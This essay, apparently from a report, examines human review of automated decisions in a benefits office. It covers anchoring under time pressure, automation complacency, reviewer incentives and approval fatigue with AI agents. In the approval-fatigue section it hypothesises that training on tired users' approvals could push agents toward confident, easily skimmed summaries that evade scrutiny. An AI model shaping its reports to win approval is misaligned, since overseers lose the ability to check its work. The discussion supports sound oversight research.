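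Huq also challenges the assumption that a human decision is more dignified. Going before an official who sizes you up in a few minutes can be humiliating, and the official may simply dislike you. A machine doesn't judge people in that way. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese adds that eBay users who use its automated dispute tool are more likely to return to the site than users who never have a dispute. This is weak evidence that the tool benefits users, because frequent shoppers probably have more disputes and are also more likely to return. His stronger point is that some people wait years for an official's decision and might prefer a quick automated one.

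Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to inferring the merits of machines from the flaws of people. They think decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which such arguments overlook. This is a reason to keep a person only where she has time to attend to those considerations, since an official with four minutes and a script can offer a claimant little that the software could not.

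A claimant may also want reasons for a decision. Huq replies that governments often give none, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that designers build their reasons into the software when they choose its data and goals. But a designer's reasons for choosing the data won't tell a claimant why the office refused her, which she needs to know to challenge the decision.

*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that this right, as it exists in European data-protection law, has failed on every count, from accuracy to dignity. Adam-Prassl proposes involving people before, after and above the loop instead. In the claims office, people could set the rules, hear appeals and audit the results, without anyone signing each refusal.

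### Taking the blame

An organisation should answer to the people it decides about. Those people need someone who can explain a decision, put it right and bear the consequences if it was careless. The easiest person to name is whoever handled the decision last, even if she could not have changed it. M.C. Elish, whose work Crootof and colleagues draw on, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and protects the system and the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

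Crootof and colleagues describe how this happened after the destroyer USS John McCain hit another ship in 2017 and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system had been making errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that manual mode switched off several safeguards and let sailors at different stations transfer the steering by accident. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system across its destroyers.

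A benefits office can do the same thing on a smaller scale by printing an employee's name on a refusal that she had four minutes to check. It is fair to hold her responsible for an error only if she had time to find it and could have changed the result without being punished. Otherwise, the manager who set her quota or chose the refusal threshold should answer for it. Accountability therefore requires the organisation to name someone who controls the part of the process that goes wrong, but it doesn't require a reviewer on every case.

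### Acting when the system fails

A person can be kept as a backup for when the software is broken or switched off. She doesn't need to outperform it to be useful then. Better software makes such moments rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system, and found that Boeing had misled the regulator about the system. As a result, the pilots, who were supposed to be the backup, had training materials without adequate information about it. Boeing had also considered and rejected a cockpit light to show when the system failed to activate.

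A claims office that wants a human backup for its software would need employees who can still settle a claim from the documents alone and who have the authority to halt the software. Approving its drafts all year prepares them poorly for this, so they would do better to decide some claims with the software turned off.

### What people say they want

Surveys can show whether people value a human decision enough to give up something else for it. In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, the law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch describe surveying about 4,000 people. Each person imagined one of four decisions: winning a coffee-shop gift card, getting a bank loan, joining a trial of a promising treatment, or facing a fine of several hundred dollars for a traffic offence. Bambauer and Risch randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm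 to make the decision, described the cost, speed and accuracy of both, and let them switch.

Overall, 52% of respondents chose the algorithm. When one option made many errors and the other made few, 74% chose the more accurate one. When the survey gave no information about accuracy, 65% chose the human. A better price raised the algorithm's share from 43% to 61%. Respondents tended to stay with the option the survey first assigned them, so an office's default will influence how many people ask for a human.

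Higher stakes seemed to make people slightly more likely to want a human, but something else must also affect the choice. For the traffic fine, 56% chose a person. The algorithm was chosen by 56% for the gift card and 58% for the bank loan, although a loan matters far more than a gift card. People may want to explain themselves to someone when they are accused of something.

According to Crootof and colleagues, Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found that people considered a decision less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. But it mattered far more whether someone had gathered the data for that particular decision or a third party had compiled it. An office that wants its decisions to seem legitimate might therefore do better to stop buying data than to add a reviewer.

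Both studies predate the wide use of chatbots, so attitudes may have changed. Bambauer and Risch also made people choose between a human and an algorithm before they knew the outcome. Someone who chooses a fast algorithm to decide on her loan might still want to speak to a person if it turns her down, and their survey didn't offer that combination.

### When purposes conflict

Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals shows how one purpose can defeat another. *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public-law blog AUSPUBLAW, describes a tool that reads the hearing transcript and the evidence and drafts a ruling. A human referee reviews the draft and signs it if she agrees. The plan aims to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. At that pace, a referee could issue 96 rulings in an eight-hour day instead of fewer than three.

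A referee kept on those terms cannot also provide friction, because the state adopted the tool to remove it. She will also struggle to justify the rulings, because five minutes is hardly enough to read a transcript, let alone form her own reasons. If she disagrees with the draft, she must revise it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. These investigations could help the agency find faults in the tool, but they could also make her reluctant to disagree. She remains formally accountable, which puts her close to the crumple zone.

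Dignity and speed conflict less if a person reviews the decision after it is made. An employee who approves a refusal beforehand never meets the claimant, who may not know that anyone looked. At a hearing afterwards, the claimant can listen to the reasons, answer them and watch someone consider the answer. Only those who object need a hearing, so an office could give each of them an hour. But the hearing comes late, and some people with good cases never ask for one. If the decision would stop someone's rent payments, for example, the office could keep paying until the hearing is over.

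The table below gives the role that best fits each purpose in the claims office and what the person needs to serve that purpose.

| Purpose | Human role | Time needed | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct errors and bias | Handle exceptions; audit samples | Enough to check the evidence independently | Change the decision, or have the software fixed |
| Make exceptions that no rule foresaw | Decide, with advice; hear appeals | Enough to learn what is unusual about the case | Depart from the rule and record why |
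| Take over when the system fails | Watch and stop | Regular practice without the software | Halt the software and decide without it |
| Slow decisions down | Approve each case | A minimum delay, whatever the workload | Hold a decision back |
| Give reasons | Hear appeals | Enough to understand this recommendation | Access to how the software reached it |
| Treat the claimant with dignity | Hear appeals | Enough to listen and reply | Reopen the decision |
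| Answer for the result | Set the rules; decide, with advice | Enough to foresee or find the likely faults | Control over whatever she is blamed for |
| Help people use the system | Interface, outside the decision itself | As long as the claimant needs | None |
| Show that someone is overseeing the system | Stand-in | Almost none | None |
| Preserve a job | Any | Working hours | None |

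## How do time pressure and routine change a reviewer's judgement?

An employee with four minutes for a claim that needs fifteen has to skip something, and if the software has already recommended refusal, she may well skip the search for reasons to pay. Psychologists describe the recommendation as an anchor, a first piece of information that pulls later judgements towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 1974 that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it as they consider other evidence, but usually not far enough. Adjusting takes effort, so people stop once they reach an answer that seems plausible, and they stop sooner when they are in a hurry.

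Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, express this as a formula. For a reviewer with no initial leaning, a simplified version is:

odds that the claim is valid = (odds from the file)^α × (odds from the recommendation)^β

A rational reviewer has both exponents at 1, α for the file and β for the recommendation. Suppose the file favours "valid" by 3 to 1 and the recommendation favours "invalid" by 2 to 1. The odds of "valid" are then 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, so she pays. An anchored reviewer gives the recommendation too much weight. If β is 2, the odds fall to 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 and she refuses. She also refuses if she gives the file too little weight. With α at 0.5 and β at 1, the odds are about 0.87.

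### Puzzles against the clock

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people recruited online to choose one medicine for each sick alien they were shown. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine for 60% of the aliens, a second-best one for 20% and a wrong one for 20%. The AI scored 0.70, counting second-best answers as half right.

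One group of participants worked without advice. The advice-first group saw the recommendation with the puzzle. The judgement-first group had to answer before seeing the recommendation and could then change their answer. A fourth group got a random mixture.

In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly chose some of them to see two clocks, one for the whole session and one that allowed 60 seconds for each alien. When the 60 seconds ran out, the digits turned red and the clock ran on into negative numbers, but nothing else happened. The table shows each group's results without the clocks and then with them.

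| Group | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | n/a |
| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| Judgement first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 0.36 → 0.44 |

The study measured over-reliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants matched. Time pressure raised over-reliance significantly when participants saw the advice first, but only marginally when they made their own judgement first. Hurried participants therefore accepted more bad recommendations, which is worse than accepting more recommendations overall.

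Time pressure hardly lowered the accuracy of people who had the AI's advice, however, while people without advice lost 15 points. The AI's answer was not the best one in 40% of the puzzles, so the 18-point rise in over-reliance affected only about seven puzzles in every hundred, and some of those still earned half marks. When the AI's answer was the best one, agreeing with it quickly was a good way to save time.

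Swaroop and colleagues split the participants into a half that over-relied more on the AI and a half that over-relied less. Even under time pressure, the half that over-relied less did better than both the AI alone and people without advice, while the other half did not beat the AI. People who reject bad recommendations will naturally score higher, so the researchers also sorted participants by their over-reliance in the first ten minutes and looked at their performance in the next ten, where the pattern mostly held.

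An earlier experiment with 159 people gave weaker results. Each person worked four five-minute shifts, two with the clocks and two without, in alternation. With advice first, over-reliance rose from 0.51 to 0.56, which could be due to chance. The results may have been weaker partly because people kept hurrying after the clocks disappeared. Those who started without clocks were much slower in that first shift than in their later shift without clocks. Their over-reliance in the first shift also did not predict their later over-reliance, but it did for people who started with clocks.

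This suggests that more time might not restore reviewers' judgement. But practice would have made people faster at the puzzles anyway, and the failed prediction was tested on only 41 people. The experiment also covers only habits that lasted for minutes, so it can't show whether claims staff would still skim files a month after their manager halved the quota.

Puzzles are useful because each has a known answer. The researchers in the larger experiment also assigned the clocks at random, so the clocks must have caused the difference. But everything participants needed was on the screen, so the experiment can't show how haste affects a reviewer's use of outside knowledge, such as what a caller told a child-protection worker. The puzzles were also new to the participants, who probably had to think about each one, unlike an employee on her thousandth claim, and carelessness harmed no patients.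 The experiment is good evidence that haste can raise over-reliance, but a poor guide to how much it would do so in an office or a hospital.

### Whether more time undoes the anchor

Rastogi and colleagues tested the effect of giving people more time. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, and showed them predictions from an AI described as 85% accurate. For eight students, the researchers replaced the AI's correct prediction with a wrong one, choosing cases where participants should know enough to notice. Participants disagreed with 48% of these errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with about 10% of the other predictions whatever the time limit. More time therefore made them better at choosing when to disagree.

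A second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. Participants had three useful facts about each student that the AI lacked. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people with 25 seconds to decide got 61.8% of the cases right working alone, but only 37.5% right if they saw the AI's prediction. Both groups had the same time limit, so the time limit alone does not explain the gap. Telling participants that the AI had low confidence raised accuracy among those who saw its prediction to 43.8%, still far below the accuracy of people working alone.

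Accuracy over all cases was 61% to 62% in every group, because the recommendation helped when it was right. Having less time did not always make participants agree with the AI more. When the AI was confident, participants who had only 10 seconds for such cases agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 88% for participants who had 18 seconds for every case. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the first group learned to distrust the AI, because they got more time only when its predictions were shaky.

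The effect of time pressure also depends on when in the decision it occurs. A reviewer who answers before seeing the AI's advice can be short of time for her first answer or for reconsidering it. Cao and colleagues varied the two separately, in an experiment that Swaroop and colleagues summarise. Less time for the first answer did not consistently raise reliance on the AI, and less time to reconsider usually lowered it. One explanation is that hurried people keep the answer they already have, which here is their own. An office that asks reviewers to judge first and then rushes their second look could therefore replace over-reliance on the AI with under-reliance.

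### Faces, queues and tumour cells

Passport officers reportedly have 40 to 70 seconds for each passenger. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photos were of the same person. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial-recognition system, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

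Participants' first answers were right about 63% of the time after two seconds and about 68% after ten. The system's help raised these figures to 78% and 80%, nearly closing the gap, but participants did worse than the system alone at every time limit. They changed their minds more often when rushed, in 17.7% of cases after two seconds and 14.8% after ten.

Hua and colleagues also expected rushed participants to accept more of the system's errors, but found no significant increase. The system made only two errors at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase. Wrong advice reduced the share of correct answers by 44% when participants had two seconds and by 31% when they had ten, a difference in the expected direction.

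The extra reliance in this experiment can be explained without anchoring. Participants gave more wrong first answers after a two-second look, so they disagreed with an accurate system more often and had more reason to switch. They also switched mainly when they were unsure. Those who had guessed switched to match the system about 30% of the time, compared with about 7% for those who felt certain. These rates were almost the same whether the system was right or wrong, so participants seem to have gone by their own doubts rather than any sense of when the system was mistaken.

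Following advice doesn't always save time, because deciding whether to follow it takes time too. In *Algorithm Reliance*, a laboratory experiment, participants served customers who arrived slowly or quickly, and had a good algorithm, a worse one or none to help them. They were more willing to use the advice when customers arrived quickly and when the algorithm was good. But only participants with both fast arrivals and the good algorithm served customers faster than people without an algorithm. They worked especially fast towards the end, as they increasingly accepted the advice by default. Participants with the worse algorithm made slightly poorer recommendations than those with none.

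Pathologists also lean more on an AI's suggestion when they work under a time limit. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which extends earlier work by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue, with a time limit for half of the images. The AI improved their estimates overall and reduced the harm from hurrying. Wrong advice did not mislead them more often under time pressure, but when they were misled, their estimates were further from the truth. Time pressure also increased the influence of the AI's figure on their estimates in general, though the figure influenced experienced pathologists less.

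A percentage can show an algorithm's influence on a reviewer when a yes/no decision would not. For example, a pathologist who would have said 20% might see the AI's figure of 50% and say 30% if she has time, or 40% if she doesn't. A benefits officer who moves just as far towards "refuse" may still pay the claim, so nobody would notice the influence until it changed the decision in a closer case.

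*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports similar figures from 560 assessments of the same kind. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the AI's estimate to 1 for adopting it, the average rose from 0.49 without a time limit to 0.55 with one. The pathologists' confidence hardly changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5, so asking them whether they felt rushed into agreement might not have revealed that they were relying more on the AI. The two papers may describe the same pathologists, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

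### When a hurried person should follow the machine

Haste lowers a person's accuracy but not the software's. If a reviewer can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, she should go with her own judgement or the software's, whichever is right more often. The alien-treating participants working alone scored 0.66 without the clocks, close to the AI's 0.70, but only 0.51 with them. After two seconds, the face-matchers were right 63% of the time and the software 92%. Both groups were right to rely on the machine more when they were rushed, and the face-matchers should have relied on it much more than they did.

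*The PERFORM Study* (Martinelli, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison in medicine. It gave 60 multiple-choice cases to 24 trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology and, separately, to eight language models. The trainees got 73.2% of the untimed cases right and 49.6% of the timed ones. The models got 76.9% and 67.5%. A time limit shouldn't hurry a language model, so the models' lower score on the timed cases suggests that those cases were harder. The trainees' score fell by about 14 percentage points more than the models' did, and time pressure could account for that difference.

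The average trainee did nearly as well as the average model when given enough time, but much worse when rushed. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap would probably be larger today. But trainees in their final year matched the three best models overall, so the comparison depends on the trainee's experience. Nobody in this study saw a model's advice, so it shows only how trainees and models compare when working separately.

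Over-reliance and accuracy can rise together. The claims reviewer from earlier overrode 40 of 100 wrong recommendations and 60 of 900 right ones, which lowered accuracy from 90% to 88%. Suppose a new quota leaves her less time, and she now overrides 20 of the wrong recommendations and 10 of the right ones. She accepts 80% of the wrong recommendations instead of 60%, but accuracy rises to 91% because she overrides far fewer right ones. An office that measured only her over-reliance would wrongly conclude that the quota had made her decisions worse.

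Time pressure makes decisions worse when the reviewer's overrides were useful. The hotline staff in Allegheny County could catch miscalculated scores partly because they had time to look up a family's history. With shorter calls, they would probably have lost this advantage, and following the score more closely would have meant accepting errors they used to catch. Following the software under pressure is therefore the better choice when it is more accurate than a hurried person and the reviewer can't quickly see signs of an error in the case.

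The seriousness of each error also matters. In the office that considers a wrongful refusal five times as bad as a wrongful payment, a hurried employee should not sign a refusal based on a score of 70%. She only has to compare the score with the 83% threshold, which software can also do. If following a fixed rule is the best she can do in four minutes, the office gains no accuracy by having her do it, and she could use her eight hours to read 32 claims properly instead.

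### Why attention fades without a clock

A reviewer who gets her fifteen minutes back may still not use them, because she has little reason to when the software is good. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarises it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses her skills and her sense of what is going on. This leaves her least prepared for the rare moments when she has to step in.

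If a reviewer checks 32 claims a day and the software is wrong 10% of the time, she has about three errors to find each day. At 1%, she has about one every three days, and at 0.1%, about one every six weeks. After a month of correct recommendations, she has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, so even if she is diligent, each file seems less worth reading closely.

The psychologist Nicolas Spatola reports that people can keep relying on software after it stops performing well. His opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) draws on his own experiments, in which people used assistance that simply gave them the answer. They relied on it more over time, and when it later gave wrong answers, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. He argues that productivity targets strengthen this habit, because an official who questions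 the system bears the consequences herself.

Better software may lead people to take less care. In an experiment discussed in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job applications. Recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none, according to a summary by Ethan Mollick that Collins quotes.

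Loss of skill works more slowly than loss of attention. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models it by assuming that people learn from cases that the AI gets wrong and forget when they leave cases to it. To keep her skill, a person has to work through at least this share of cases herself:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the share of cases that the AI gets wrong, φ is how quickly the reviewer learns from such a case, and γ is how quickly her skill fades when she leaves a case to the AI. Suppose she learns ten times as fast as she forgets. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, she has to work through a third of the cases. If it is wrong 1% of the time, she has to work through 91%, because she learns from so few of them. *The Institutional Window* also arrives at more than nine cases in ten for radiology, where the AI is good.

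These high figures depend on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking a correct answer. In another version of the paper's model, they do learn something, and better AI still requires more practice unless checking a correct answer teaches exactly as much as diagnosing a failure, though the increase can be very small. If checking a correct answer teaches half as much, the required shares in the example are 14% and 17% instead of 33% and 91%. So a reviewer who works through each correct case may keep most of her skill, while one who only signs off may lose it. A later section describes measurements of skill loss among doctors who perform endoscopies.

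### What attention costs

An office could try paying its reviewers to stay alert. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, found that this becomes more expensive as the software improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). In their model, a reviewer can either put effort into checking the software's answer or just submit it. The office can't see how much effort she makes, so it can base her pay only on whether her decisions turn out to be right.

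Suppose a reviewer would need at least £2 to read a file properly, and that doing so catches 80% of the software's errors. The office pays her a bonus for each correct decision. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, reading the file raises her chance of earning the bonus by 8 percentage points (80% of 10%). The bonus must then be at least £25, because 8% of £25 is £2. The table shows what happens as the software improves, if each wrong decision costs the office £1,000.

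| Software's error rate | Value to the office of reading one file | Reviewer's effort | Bonus needed for each correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £80 | £2 | £25 |
| 1% | £8 | £2 | £250 |
| 0.1% | £0.80 | £2 | £2,500 |

The reviewer collects the bonus on almost every claim whether or not she reads the file, because the software is usually right. At an error rate of 10%, the office pays about £25 for a reading worth £80. At 0.1%, reading isn't worth the effort. The paradox is in the middle row, where reading a file is worth £8 and costs only £2 of effort, but the office would have to pay about £250 to make sure it happens.

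With a bonus like this, the necessary payment grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the software's error rate. Yin and colleagues also consider more complex schemes, such as a large bonus for a long run of correct decisions. They prove that the payment must still rise without limit as p approaches zero, but the minimum they derive grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 0.1% makes 1/p a hundred times as large but only triples its logarithm. So only the simplest schemes are certain to make a reviewer very expensive.

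The result also depends on pay never falling below zero. If the office in the middle row could fine the reviewer £250 for each wrong decision, she would have the same reason to read the file, but would pay the fine on only one claim in 500. The threat of losing a good job can work in a similar way. But offices often never learn that a decision was wrong, and fining a reviewer for an error she had little chance of finding would make her a moral crumple zone. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the claims and paying reviewers to find them, so that the reward for attention doesn't depend on the software's error rate.

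According to Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon's analysis implies that a rational manager might delay adopting better software, drop human review, or even prefer less reliable software because it keeps people engaged. The analysis also implies that software with predictable weaknesses is cheaper to oversee than software whose errors could be anywhere. An employee who knows the software often misreads handwritten tenancy agreements can concentrate on those, where errors are still common enough to be worth looking for.

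Reviewers don't know the true error rate, so their effort depends on what they believe it is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how mistaken beliefs of this kind determine whether better AI improves joint results. In the example above, a reviewer who thinks the software is wrong 0.1% of the time, when the real figure is 1%, would expect to earn only 20p from reading, even with the £250 bonus. She would sign without reading and seldom find out that she was mistaken.

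### Approval fatigue

The reviewers discussed so far check one recommendation per case, but AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, can ask for permission repeatedly during a single task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls the result approval fatigue, in which users see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. To judge each request properly, a user would have to remember the agent's plan, know what it has already done and foresee what the next step might damage, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it.

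Users cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents, for example, often treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts make sense while the agent behaves as expected, but they fail when it departs from its plan or its code has a fault that nobody thought to test for, and those are the cases where a reviewer is needed.

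The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of good work when they train or evaluate a system. Tired users are more likely to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training on their approvals would produce more such summaries, which are harder to scrutinise. This is a hypothesis about how several known effects could combine, and the paper does not measure the whole loop in practice.

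One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a plan is still under way. It adds that agents are changing too quickly for people to learn their weaknesses. This is reasonable, but the paper argues for a position, and much of its evidence on agents comes from users' own reports and early studies. Older research on automation gives better grounds for expecting attention to fade. It doesn't show how quickly this happens with agents, or whether users who have seen an agent delete their files approve the next request as readily.

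## How can an organisation make time for judgement, or make up for its lack?

Suppose the claims office receives 500 claims a day and has three reviewers, each with six hours for reading files. Between them they have 1,080 minutes, or about 2.2 minutes a claim. If a real check takes ten minutes, they can check 108 claims a day, just over a fifth of the total.

The office would need 14 reviewers to check every claim. A lender could instead take on fewer cases by closing applications for a week, but a benefits office usually has to accept whatever arrives. The remaining option is to check 108 claims properly and protect the other 392 in some other way.

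If the office gave each of the 500 claims 2.2 minutes, hardly any would get a real check, and in some of the experiments on haste, rushed people accepted more wrong recommendations. The office might still prefer this, because it could then report that a person had reviewed every decision.

### Choosing which cases to check

A check helps only if the recommendation is wrong and the reviewer notices, so its value is roughly:

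value of a check = chance of an error × chance that the reviewer corrects it × harm avoided

Suppose reviewers correct 60% of the errors they review. A refusal has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a wrongful refusal would do £2,000 of harm because the family would lose its flat. Checking it is worth £120. Checking a one-off payment of £150 with a 30% chance of being wrong is worth only £27. The office should check the refusal first, although it is less likely to be wrong. A fuller calculation would subtract the harm reviewers do when they override correct recommendations.

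The harm depends partly on whether the office can undo the decision. It can later pay someone the money it wrongly refused her, but that won't get back the flat she lost in the meantime.

The software can also give a confident score to a claim unlike any in its training data, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to unusual cases. The office should therefore look for signs that don't depend on the score, such as contradictory records or a letter in which the claimant explains what went wrong.

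Even then, some errors will have a high confidence score, ordinary stakes and a normal-looking file. Only random checks can find these. Suppose reviewers check 90 claims each day chosen by priority and 18 drawn at random from the other 410. If the software is wrong on 2% of those 410, it makes about eight errors a day, and reviewers catch about one every three days through the random checks. This hardly reduces the number of errors, but over a year of 250 working days reviewers check 4,500 random claims and find about 90 mistakes. The office can then estimate the error rate to within half a percentage point and see whether the mistakes have a common cause.

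American laboratories that read cervical smears, which are slides of cells that may show early signs of cancer, have to combine both methods. Under the federal rule *Laboratory Requirements*, a second person must reread at least 10% of the smears that the first reader called negative. These must include random cases as well as smears from patients with a higher risk of cervical cancer, and the second reading must be complete before the results go out. A first reader who can't tell which slides will be reread also has a reason to take care over all of them.

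### Gaining time

The easiest way to make time for judgement is to cut the time reviewers spend on other tasks. *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) describes an Indianapolis laboratory whose smear readers spent about a minute a slide checking that clerks had typed in the patient's details correctly. If reviewers in the claims office spend three of their ten minutes per claim copying details between computer systems, ending the copying would let them check 154 claims a day instead of 108. But the office should keep any comparison of records that reveals wrong inputs, since such comparisons allowed hotline staff in Allegheny County to catch miscalculated scores.

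A provisional decision lets the office act now and check later. For example, it could start paying a claim on the day it arrives and give reviewers a week to confirm it. This helps when the workload is uneven. If 250 claims need a check on the first of the month and 60 on each of the next four days, a same-day deadline would leave reviewers about four minutes for each of the 250. With a week, they could give all 490 claims ten minutes each.

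However, a later deadline doesn't make up for a permanent shortage of reviewers. If all 500 daily claims need checking and the office can check only 108, the backlog grows by 392 every day.

A waiting period can also bring in new information. Before the office stops someone's payments or takes money from her wages, it could send her a notice and wait two weeks, so that she can send the missing receipt. The notice has to go somewhere she will see it, which was a problem with Michigan's fraud questionnaires. As with appeals, the office could keep paying in the meantime, because even a provisional refusal can leave someone unable to pay her rent.

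Earlier warnings give reviewers more time before a fixed deadline. If a tenancy document expires on the 30th, the software could flag it on the 10th instead of the 29th. This works well for dates, which the office knows in advance. Predictions are usually less accurate further ahead, so earlier warnings based on them will include more false alarms, and reviewers could spend the time they gained dismissing those.

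### Getting people to use the time

Extra time doesn't help if reviewers spend it agreeing with the software. Designers can try to make people think before they accept a recommendation, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while the forcing designs made participants either answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

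When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate suggestions and 27% of the time with forcing. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time for the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

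Across all the meals, participants found the right ingredient about equally often with forcing (57%) and without it (56%). Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, so it must have lowered accuracy by about five points on the rest. A benefits office might still accept that trade-off if the software's errors were mostly wrongful refusals and the reviewers' new errors were mostly wrongful payments.

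Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An office that let its staff vote on the interface might therefore end up with the one that causes the most over-reliance.

Forcing doesn't work equally well for everyone. In the meal experiment, people who enjoy demanding mental work gained more from it on average. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy such work.

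Pauses also use up the time the office is trying to save. Thirty seconds on each of 500 claims would take 250 minutes, almost a quarter of the reviewers' day. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a less time-consuming version, which made users wait ten seconds before deciding, but only when their trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. This reduced inappropriate reliance and made decisions more accurate. When trust was low, showing users a message for ten seconds that the AI was "thinking" did neither. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) points out that even a short pause may be too long in emergency medicine.

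Reviewers may also side with an algorithm because disagreeing takes more effort. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation of psychologists working with a diagnostic AI, requiring one more click to override the AI pushed decisions towards its recommendation. A simulation can't show how large this effect would be among real clinicians. Many offices create a similar imbalance by asking for a written reason only when a reviewer disagrees. Asking for one sentence of evidence for agreeing as well as for disagreeing would remove it.

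Explanations can help if they make checking quicker. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A paragraph about why a claim looks invalid probably wouldn't meet that test, but a link to the page of the tenancy agreement with the wrong date might. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) explores another option, in which the software sets out evidence for and against each answer the person is considering, without necessarily recommending one.

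### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

If a reviewer judges first, the office doesn't have to show her the algorithm's recommendation every time. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, trained a model to determine when to show it. They used 6,250 earlier predictions people had made of how likely defendants were to violate the terms of their release. The model learned to predict whether the algorithm's estimate was better than the person's, based on the facts of the case and both estimates.

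They then tested the model on 1,096 online participants, who each assessed 50 defendants. Participants first gave their own estimate, and in most groups they could change it if they saw the algorithm's estimate. The table shows their average scores. A perfect score is 1, and large errors count disproportionately.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
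| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 |
| In every case | 0.770 |
| When the model predicted that it would help | 0.781 |
| Whenever it really was more accurate | 0.825 |

The model showed advice in 37% of cases, and it was right about whether to show advice 74% of the time. Participants did better with this selected advice than with constant advice, but slightly worse than the algorithm alone, which scored 0.801. On another measure, which doesn't give large errors extra weight, they did slightly better than the algorithm. The last row of the table is only an upper limit, because nobody can know in advance which estimate will be more accurate.

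Participants accepted 74% of the selected advice but only 31% of the constant advice. They also accepted 68% of the advice that appeared at random, so good selection can't be the whole reason for the difference. People may pay more attention to advice when they see it less often.

The gain came with a different mix of errors. Participants with selected advice wrongly rated fewer defendants as likely to violate their terms (23%, against 38% with constant advice), but missed more of those who did (51% against 42%). An office would have to weigh those errors before adopting the method. The method would also save little time, because the reviewer has to form her own view of every case.

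### Safeguards set in advance

For the 392 claims that nobody checks, people can do much of the thinking beforehand. The simplest safeguard is to limit what the software may do. The office could let it approve claims but never refuse them, or make it stop when it has refused twice as many claims as on a normal day. The second limit would catch a sudden fault, but not one that had affected the normal figure from the start.

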